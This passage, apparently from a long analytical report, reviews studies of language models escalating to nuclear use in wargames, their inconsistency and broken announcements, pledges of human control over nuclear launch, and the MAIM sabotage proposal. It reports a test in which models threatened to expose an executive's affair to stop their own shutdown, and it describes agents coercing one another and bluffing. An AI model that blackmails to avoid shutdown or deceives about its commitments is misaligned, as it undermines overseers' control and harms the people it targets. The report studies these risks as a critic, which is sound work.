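At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. This may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the count includes two options above that level that Payne worded as threats. Claude described one of them as "staying below actual nuclear use". Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an action that was already extreme.

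Threats rarely made an opponent back down. The models issued 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent lowered its level of action on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude only 34, but their success rates were almost the same. Opponents de-escalated after 18 per cent of actions at the tactical level or above according to the main text, but after 4 of 28 (14 per cent) according to an appendix.

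These rates need to be compared with how often models lowered their actions when nobody had threatened them. The threats achieved something only if that rate was lower. Lowering an action for one turn is also much weaker than meeting a demand, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

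The models were free to act differently from what they announced, so the announcements were not commitments. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of the scale, but in the middle, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than announced in 70 per cent of cases. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. The tournament therefore tests ordinary threats between players who can bluff. An opponent that ignores such a threat might respond differently to one it knew to be binding.

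Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Under the rules, models were told when their own actions had been accidents and were invited to say so, but none ever told its opponent. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, without considering that they might be mistakes. If a commitment device misfired, its owner would badly need the target to believe that it was a mistake.

### The effect of deadlines

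Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but two of six with one.

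GPT-5.2's stated reasoning fits the change. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". When turns remained, it could hold back and still have a chance to recover.

The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that defeat would end the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the effect of time can't be fully separated from the effect of the story. The result still matters for commitment devices, because a machine that will punish at a fixed hour puts its target in a similar position, with a deadline and a great deal to lose. In theory, such a target chooses between giving in and taking the punishment, but GPT-5.2 never made a concession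 and used its last turns to escalate.

### Did credibility speed up the fighting?

Deterrence theory suggests that two sides who believe each other's threats should be careful. Payne concludes that belief can have the opposite effect, and calls this a credibility trap. The main evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself:

| Players | How credible each found the other | First nuclear step | Length of game |
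|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Credibility was high between the two copies of Claude, and they fought a short, violent war. It was also high between the two copies of GPT-5.2, but in 40 turns neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The pair with the lowest credibility took its first nuclear step sooner than any other pair. The table shows at most that high credibility doesn't guarantee restraint. It can't show that credibility caused any of these outcomes, because each pair played only one game and the two high-credibility pairs played different scenarios.

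The rules are another possible explanation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead ended the game by knockout. Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended by knockout. Combat reduced both sides' forces, but the rules listed mutual destruction as an ending only if both sides chose full-scale nuclear war in the same turn.

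A small change to the game of Chicken shows what such rules do. Suppose that when neither driver swerves, one of them wins at random instead of both crashing. Each then gets 1 or -1 with equal chances, or 0 on average. A driver who expects the other to go straight gets 0 on average by going straight too, and -1 by swerving. A driver who expects the other to swerve gets 1 by going straight and 0 by swerving. Going straight is now better in both cases, even if each driver also loses something when neither swerves, as long as that loss is below 1. In ordinary Chicken, each driver loses 10 in a crash, which is why a believable threat to go straight makes the other driver swerve.

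Under rules like these, an opponent can learn from a believable threat how far it has to go to win. Two players who trust each other's announcements would escalate quickly, as the copies of Claude did, without deterrence failing in the usual sense. The rules also help explain why the concessions went unused, since a player that conceded would give up territory and get nothing in return.

The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same rules produced a war of seven turns and a stalemate of 40. Claude never chose full-scale war, and GPT-5.2 accepted defeat in four games when it could have escalated further. Some restraint seems to have come from the models themselves, in amounts that differed between them.

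Changing the payoffs would help to test for a credibility trap. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler repeated game in which each side either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing, but the second-best result is for both to do nothing, so peace has a value of its own. If models that believed each other still attacked quickly in such a game, the case for a credibility trap would be much stronger.

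### Asking the same question five times

Long games produce vivid behaviour but few repetitions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead used many short scenarios. Researchers at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI wrote 151 of them, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

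In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of any model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

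This result may differ from Payne's finding of nuclear use in almost every game because the two tests work differently. A game of 20 turns gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, and Payne's rules rewarded it for doing so. In the benchmark, a model makes a single recommendation and isn't rewarded for any answer.

A model that recommends nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of its answers, and nuclear use almost never, may be treating a threat as something its government can later decide not to carry out. If a commitment device would carry out the threat automatically, recommending the threat would mean recommending nuclear use against any target that refused to comply, so an adviser that missed this difference would be most dangerous when threats were binding.

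How often the models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on which country they were advising. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers given to China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

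Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This significantly raised the rate of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. A version that mentioned a tactical rather than a strategic strike had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

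A model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Google's Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Much of DeepSeek's apparent aggression was inconsistency, since 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer.

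### What inconsistency does to a threat

Five matching answers are a demanding test of consistency, since a model that chose the same option 90 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time. But the test is far too weak to show that errors are rare. A model with a 13 per cent chance of giving a different answer would still pass about half the time. To be 95 per cent confident that a model goes wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without an error. For one in a million, the tester would need about three million.

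A machine that punishes inconsistently can still make effective threats. Take the earlier example of a target that loses 1 by giving in and 1,000 if the machine punishes it. Suppose the machine punishes 90 per cent of targets that refuse and, by mistake, 10 per cent of those that comply. The target then loses an average of 900 by refusing and 101 by complying, so it should comply, even though the machine destroys one in ten targets that do. When the punishment is this severe, the threat works as long as refusing is clearly more dangerous than complying.

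The owner has more reason to worry. In the earlier example, threatening total destruction was worthwhile only if the chance of disaster stayed below 1 per cent. A careful owner would therefore reject a machine like this, but a desperate or overconfident one might notice only that the target had given in.

Engineers could reduce some of the inconsistency. The benchmark left the models' usual randomness in place and shuffled the order of the options each time. An owner could turn the randomness down, or run the model several times and take the majority answer. If each run is independently right 90 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right about 99 per cent of the time. A majority vote doesn't help when the question itself causes the error, because all five runs share that error. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewording a crisis scenario changed models' decisions,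 and a real crisis would never match the wording of a test.

Models' consistency also depends on the kind of question. When the scenario was about whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, the models gave five identical answers to 99 per cent of prompts, almost always against doing so. A commitment device would need an answer to a narrower question than how far to escalate, such as whether troops have left a province, and models might answer that more consistently. The hard cases would be partial or disputed withdrawals, which are also the most likely if a target tries to comply while giving up as little as possible.

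### One model, several characters

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and in a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which asked nine models for a single decision in the last round of a board game. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons facing one that had none and couldn't retaliate. Launching always won the game, and the prompt said that the leadership expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and the language.

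The same model recommended nuclear use almost always in this game, in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in the benchmark, and at a rate somewhere in between in Payne's tournament, depending on the deadline. No single figure can describe how readily it recommends nuclear use. The differences between these studies are better evidence that results depend on how a prompt defines success than that models have become more or less dangerous since 2024.

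Language also affected whether some models launched. When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, neither of which was in the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

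An instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate. An inspector checking a rival's system could easily overlook this instruction because it looks harmless, so the inspector would need to see the whole configuration, including every instruction the model would receive in a crisis.

Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Launching in a game where that is the winning move isn't much evidence of what a model would do if connected to real weapons. But a model can't always tell a simulation from reality, and an owner who wanted it to fire could describe the real decision as a game.

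All the models in these experiments are older than the best available in October 2026, and Payne warned that newer versions might behave differently. The results are most useful for showing how the models' behaviour varies. An owner building a commitment device would probably train a model for the purpose, and that training could override the model's default restraint or aggression. The owner would still have to show that the trained model behaved the same way however the situation was described.

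### When models make the threats

The models in the tournament had to make a statement of resolve every turn, so it is unsurprising that they threatened each other, but some of the threats were extreme. Facing a deadline, Gemini threatened to launch everything at its opponent's population centres unless all operations stopped at once, and added that "we either win together or perish together".

Models have also made threats in settings unrelated to war. In 2025 Anthropic described tests in which a model managed email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Models from several companies, including Anthropic, often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to prevent the shutdown, so the tests show that models can resort to blackmail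 but don't measure how often they would do so in ordinary work.

The executive in that scenario could defeat the threat by shutting the model down before it sends the email. To make its threat credible, the model would have to schedule the message in advance and be the only one able to cancel it. Any system with access to ordinary email software could build this crude commitment device. Carrying out the threat would do the model very little harm, so blackmail is much closer to Alice's extortion of Bob than to a doomsday machine.

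*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) examines coercion between models, in a setting where one model tries to get another to approve something. Of the transcripts with coercion, 54 per cent contained a conditional threat and 65 per cent a demonstrative punishment, in which the attacker harms the target to make a point. This resembles compellence as Schelling described it. The method depended heavily on the attacking model. Some never made conditional threats, while others made them almost every time.

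The targets pointed out the coercion in 80 per cent of their refusals, and in 77 per cent they stated that the threat had no bearing on their decision. In 13 per cent of its refusals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also stated that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. Such responses come close to a policy of ignoring threats. But these figures cover only refusals, so they don't show how often the coercion worked. The targets' explanations for approving don't settle this either. They included 71 sentences that mentioned the threats or their consequences, and none gave these as a reason for approving, but a target that had given in to a threat might not say so.

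### Do models keep their word?

If models reliably did what they announced, they would have less need for commitment devices. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), models played ten rounds of several standard games, publicly announcing a move before they acted. The table shows how often they made a different move from the one they had announced when every player was the same model.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
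|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (sharing a bill equally) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol (avoiding a crowded bar) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons (sparing a shared resource) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (paying a cost for the group) | 29% | 62% | 66% |

No model reliably kept its promises in every game. Llama almost always broke them in the diner's dilemma and almost always kept them in the tragedy of the commons. A model's record in one kind of dispute is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another, which makes reputation a weaker substitute for a binding device.

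Behaviour also changed over repeated rounds. In a game about contributing to a public good, GPT broke its word 97 per cent of the time in the first round and 5 per cent in the last. Claude's rate fell from 100 to 8 per cent. A crisis over an existential threat might happen only once, so the first-round figures are probably more relevant.

Breaking these announcements carries no penalty. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) comes closer to a commitment device by writing the threat into a model's instructions. In a simulation where agents share a resource, one agent announces that it will take 25 units a month and will destroy the entire supply if anyone objects. It is instructed to follow through and never negotiate. This is a miniature doomsday machine, since the agent would lose the resource too. But the agent is bound only as far as it obeys its prompt. It is also instructed to escalate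 when challenged, so it must judge what counts as a challenge.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's visible programs bound the models that wrote them more firmly, because the programs made the moves, but their games weren't crises. None of these experiments let a model choose whether to bind itself during a nuclear crisis in a way that its opponent could see. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes games that could be used for such a test, in which players first choose a commitment and then act within it. In the Chicken example, players with perfect devices should use them only one time in ten. Models that escalated as readily as Claude and Gemini did in Payne's tournament might bind themselves far more often. If both players did so five times in ten, they would crash in a quarter of their games instead of one in a hundred.

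## Arms control and legal limits

Governments could rule out the most dangerous AI commitment devices by agreeing that a person must always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar commitments, but only as statements of policy, without a binding treaty or inspections.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear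 weapons". Neither statement is a treaty, and neither provides for inspections or penalties.

The 2022 wording is wider because it covers the information leaders receive as well as the decision. Under the Biden-Xi wording, a government could let an AI system judge whether an attack was under way and draw up the options, as long as a person chose among them. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were in roughly that person's position.

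For commitment devices, the more serious gap is that neither text specifies when the person has to decide. A president who switches on an automated retaliation system in a crisis has, in a sense, made a human decision to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system would also carry out responses that the president had approved beforehand. A government could therefore build something close to a doomsday machine and claim to have kept its word. A tighter rule would require a fresh decision after the attack or the refusal, by somebody who is free to say no. The Biden administration came closer to this in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised human involvement in decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The commitment on termination would rule out a machine that nobody can stop.

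American law adds little so far. In the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a nuclear launch takes positive human action, but the declaration carries no penalty. A 2023 bill to block spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems did not pass. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, mentions two more bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability in military uses of AI. Congress had passed neither by late November. A statute would be a firmer commitment than a joint statement, because repealing it would take a public vote that rivals would notice. But it would bind only one country, and a secret programme could violate it.

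### Votes and dissenters

In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Despite the word "demands", Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations and create no legal duty.

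The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026), so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

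| State | Has promised human control? | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, in 2022 and 2024 | Against |
| United Kingdom, France | Yes, in 2022 | Against |
| Russia | Yes, in some form | Against |
| China | Yes, in 2024 | Abstained |
| India, Pakistan | Yes, in some form | Abstained |
| Israel | No | Against |
| North Korea | No | Against |

Jensen and colleagues reach a count of seven by including any state that has said "in some form" that humans will stay in control. India says that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", a position that a member of its parliament repeated at the UN on 19 October 2026 (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)).

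Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to control them in a particular way. North Korea, by contrast, has a 2022 law on nuclear forces that provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't mention AI, and "automatically" might refer to standing orders for officers instead of a machine. Either way, the law is a public threat to retaliate without a new decision by the leadership. The Soviet Union never made such a public threat about Perimeter.

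None of the seven states that have promised human control voted for the Assembly's demand. They may have withheld support for reasons other than a plan to automate launches. The resolution covers whole communications networks, where governments may want more automation, and a government may prefer a policy it can revise by itself. Far fewer states opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5, but the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against both.

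The 2026 NPT review conference produced no agreement on AI. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on. Negotiators had already deleted a passage about AI in nuclear command and control, which InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed in earlier drafts. If so, Russia opposed including human control in a document that nearly every country would have endorsed, even though it has itself promised such control.

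States without nuclear weapons have been more willing to call for human control over these weapons. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported on 5 December that 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons had called for full human control over the weapons at a conference. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference.

### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade talks in September 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"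 (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

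This would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, so it is broader than the 2024 statement. It is also much less solid. For now the agreement rests mostly on one American official's description of a conversation, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi proposed working together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which could refer to almost any use of AI. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that they have yet to settle which military actions count as major and how much human participation is enough.

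Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). The declaration doesn't mention AI. It set no time frame for the dialogue and contained no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

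The US and Chinese armed forces both have reasons to reduce the time people spend on decisions. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. Frudd reports that in September the US Secretary of War announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Why a pledge of human control is hard to verify

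The owner of a doomsday machine has to prove that nobody can stop it, while a government that promises human control has to prove that nothing can launch without a person. The government could let foreign officers watch a crew turn its keys, but that would show only that one way of launching requires a person. The officers would also have to rule out any hidden connection that lets a sensor launch a missile automatically.

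Inspectors would have to check the launch software repeatedly, because an engineer can change it in minutes. Suppose they visit on one randomly chosen day in each 30-day month, and a government automates its launch system only during a three-day crisis. They would have a 10 per cent chance of visiting during the crisis, assuming the government still let them in.

A thorough inspection would also expose what a nuclear-armed state most wants to hide: how it sends orders, how it confirms that they are genuine, and what an enemy would have to destroy to stop them. The governments most tempted to automate are those that fear a first strike, so they would have the most to lose by opening their command systems to a rival.

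Governments may also prefer to leave rivals unsure whether retaliation is automatic. An enemy that suspects it is automatic has less reason to attack the leadership. A government could sign a pledge of human control and still encourage that suspicion by refusing all inspection, which looks like ordinary military secrecy to outsiders.

The pledge works better against coercion in at least one respect. A device meant to extract concessions has to be public, so its owner would have to break the pledge openly. Other countries could start organizing a response without needing an inspector to discover the device. But the pledge mainly adds political damage for the owner, and a government already threatening nuclear war may not care much about one more broken promise. It could also build the device in secret and announce it only once the crisis had begun.

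Physical barriers would be easier to check than code. The Soviet command rockets could launch missiles without any action by the crews at the silos. A treaty could instead require two people at each launch site to complete a circuit by hand. Inspectors could look at the switches, and rewiring hundreds of silos would take much longer than loading a new program. But this rule would make retaliation less certain if an attack killed the crews, so a state that feared a first strike would probably refuse it.

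The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest something similar for military AI in general in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, and telling them apart would require intrusive monitoring of military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognizably different, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. These differences might help inspectors identify a military system, but inspectors would still have to find out whether it needed a person's approval to fire.

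### What older agreements controlled

Limits on warheads are the most familiar kind of nuclear arms control. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, watched each other by satellite and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published a paper for the NPT conference expressing concern that the treaty's expiry left nuclear-weapon states without any binding, verifiable agreement on the size or deployment of their arsenals.

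The method worked because missiles are large, countable and slow to build, and an extra launch program is none of these. A closer precedent is the American and Russian decision to stop aiming missiles at each other in peacetime, which neither side could verify or rely on in a crisis. The SALT II treaty of 1979 offers a more useful idea. It required visible differences, related to the aircraft's function, between bombers that carried cruise missiles and those that didn't. A hand-operated switch at each silo would be a difference of that kind, although satellites couldn't see it.

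In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences so that each would remain open to retaliation and neither would feel compelled to keep building more weapons. They checked each other's compliance mainly by satellite, which was practical because the radars needed for missile defence are enormous. American intelligence found an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was working, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. The United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

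The ABM Treaty's checks relied on satellites, which can't inspect code, but its logic of protecting each side's ability to retaliate might still apply. An agreement not to attack command networks could reduce the demand for automated retaliation that Schneider and colleagues saw among teams with vulnerable networks. But cyber weapons are even harder to detect than launch programs, and spies might break into a network just to learn whether it was safe from attack.

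Hotlines need no verification because they don't prohibit anything. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a teletype link between their capitals. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion, and in 1972 they adopted rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea and agreed to meet regularly to discuss incidents. Each side could see for itself whether the other answered messages or kept its ships at a distance, and neither gained much by breaking the rules.

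This is the easiest model to copy, and the US-China incident channel appears to follow it. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But officials still had to settle the details of the AI channel when the two presidents met in Shenzhen (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon.

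A message saying that a commitment device misfired may not be enough in any case, because a deliberate attacker might send the same message to avoid retaliation. Suppose that the target thinks accident and attack are equally likely, that the owner always reports a real accident, and that an attacker would falsely claim one 80 per cent of the time. The message then raises the target's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to about 56 per cent. Rules that make accidents recognizable, such as an agreement to show the other side the machine's records within an hour, would help more. But the owner would have to accept those rules before the crisis, and sharing the records would expose some of the same secrets as an inspection.

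The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and factories to an international organization, which inspects the sites and has watched the declared stockpiles being destroyed. Members can also demand a search of a suspect site at short notice, though they have been reluctant to do so. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme for years after joining it, and foreign governments understood the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

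Automated launch software resembles biological weapons in that it needs no large stockpile, its components have ordinary uses, and a small team could hide it. A ban without inspection could fail in the same way, and other governments might learn of a violation only from a defector. Stigma might still help by pushing governments to keep such software secret, as it did with the Soviet programme, which stayed hidden partly because admitting to it would have been embarrassing. A government can't base a public threat on a weapon it keeps secret.

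Safeguards inspections come closest to a working system of continuous checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses measurements, seals and cameras to account for nuclear material in states that have renounced nuclear weapons. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and tries to detect within about a month the loss of material that could go straight into a weapon. The system depends on inspectors being able to measure the material and on the time it takes to turn that material into a bomb. It works less well against undeclared sites, such as those Iraq had before 1991.

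Counting specialized chips could help verify limits on training the largest AI models, much as tracking plutonium helps verify limits on nuclear weapons. Training these models takes tens of thousands of such chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Counting chips would do little to verify human control over launches, because a program that orders a launch when sensors detect an explosion could run on one ordinary computer, and Perimeter performed the same task with Soviet electronics.

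### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of promises. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed such an arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state tries to gain dominance over the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The steps are roughly as follows:

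1. A state fears that a rival will soon build AI that could dominate it, or that could escape human control and endanger everyone.
2. It uses spies and cyber intrusions to find out how far the project has got.
3. It covertly degrades the project, for example by having an insider corrupt a training run.
4. If that isn't enough, it openly attacks the data centres or their power supply with cyber weapons and, as a last resort, bombs them.
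5. The rival foresees all this and decides not to make the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection of each other's projects.

Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has won because it expects to be better off by doing so. This differs from mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, where a nuclear power retaliates when doing so can no longer save it. MAIM is the preventive attack from the discussion of promises, with sabotage in place of war. In that example, losing independence counted as a loss of 100 and war as a loss of 10, so the threshold for attacking was a 10 per cent risk of losing independence. If sabotage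 can prevent that outcome and counts as a loss of 2, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. The smaller loss makes the threat believable, but it also makes it worthwhile to attack on thin evidence.

Critics have concentrated on three weaknesses: nobody knows where the red line is, states can't see clearly how close a rival has come to it, and sabotage may not stop the rival or stay limited. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised versions of all three in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

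A red line is hard to draw because AI improves gradually. Instruments can detect a nuclear test from far away, but no comparable event marks the start of a bid for dominance. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at AI systems that carry out AI research without people, since progress could then accelerate too quickly for anyone to respond. They point out that deterrence survived the Cold War even though many red lines were vague. But vagueness is more dangerous when crossing the line triggers a preventive attack, because a state may cross it without knowing.

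The detection problem affects innocent projects too. Suppose that one large AI project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and that a rival's spies correctly identify 90 per cent of such bids but also flag 10 per cent of other projects. A flagged project then has only about a 15 per cent chance of being a real bid. A rival whose threshold for sabotage is 2 per cent would still attack it, and more than four in five of its attacks would hit projects that were not bids for dominance. MAIM's defenders can reply that spies should do better than this because big projects have thousands of employees and visible data centres. However, spies may find it easier to see a project's size than its purpose.

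In the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's AI capabilities, because they are most likely to miscalculate then. She proposes a faster and more open race, but Miles Brundage thinks this would lead competitors to neglect safety. Karl Mueller stresses that what leaders believe matters more than what is technically possible. Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let anyone destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or block a retaliatory strike. If he is right and leaders know it, a state with a secure nuclear arsenal has less reason to fear a rival's lead in AI or to sabotage it.

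Attribution is another difficulty, which Mueller discusses in Kreps and colleagues. Sabotage or a cyberattack may be harder to trace than a missile strike. This helps the saboteur avoid retaliation and makes it harder to deter sabotage by threatening punishment. A government could also blame a rival for an ordinary software fault.

Sabotage may only delay the target, which can restore its model from a copy, move the work elsewhere, and harden or hide its data centres, which Mueller lists among the ways to avert an attack. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, just as nuclear deterrence depended on cities staying vulnerable. The ABM Treaty kept cities vulnerable by restricting missile defences, but a company can't leave its data centres open to a foreign government without also leaving them open to thieves.

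The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Suppose that bombing a data centre carries a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, and that the attacker rates the harm of such a war at 1,000 and the harm of losing its independence at 100. The expected harm from nuclear war alone is 20, so even if the bombing were certain to work, it would be justified only if the attacker put the chance of losing its independence above 20 per cent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would start with milder steps and keep data centres away from cities, which should reduce the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the alternatives, such as an unrestrained race, may be worse. But a determined project could probably survive the mild steps, and a nuclear-armed rival might not believe the threat of the severe ones. A government that wanted to make its threat believable would then have a reason to automate the strike.

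## Designing AI agents that avoid destructive threats

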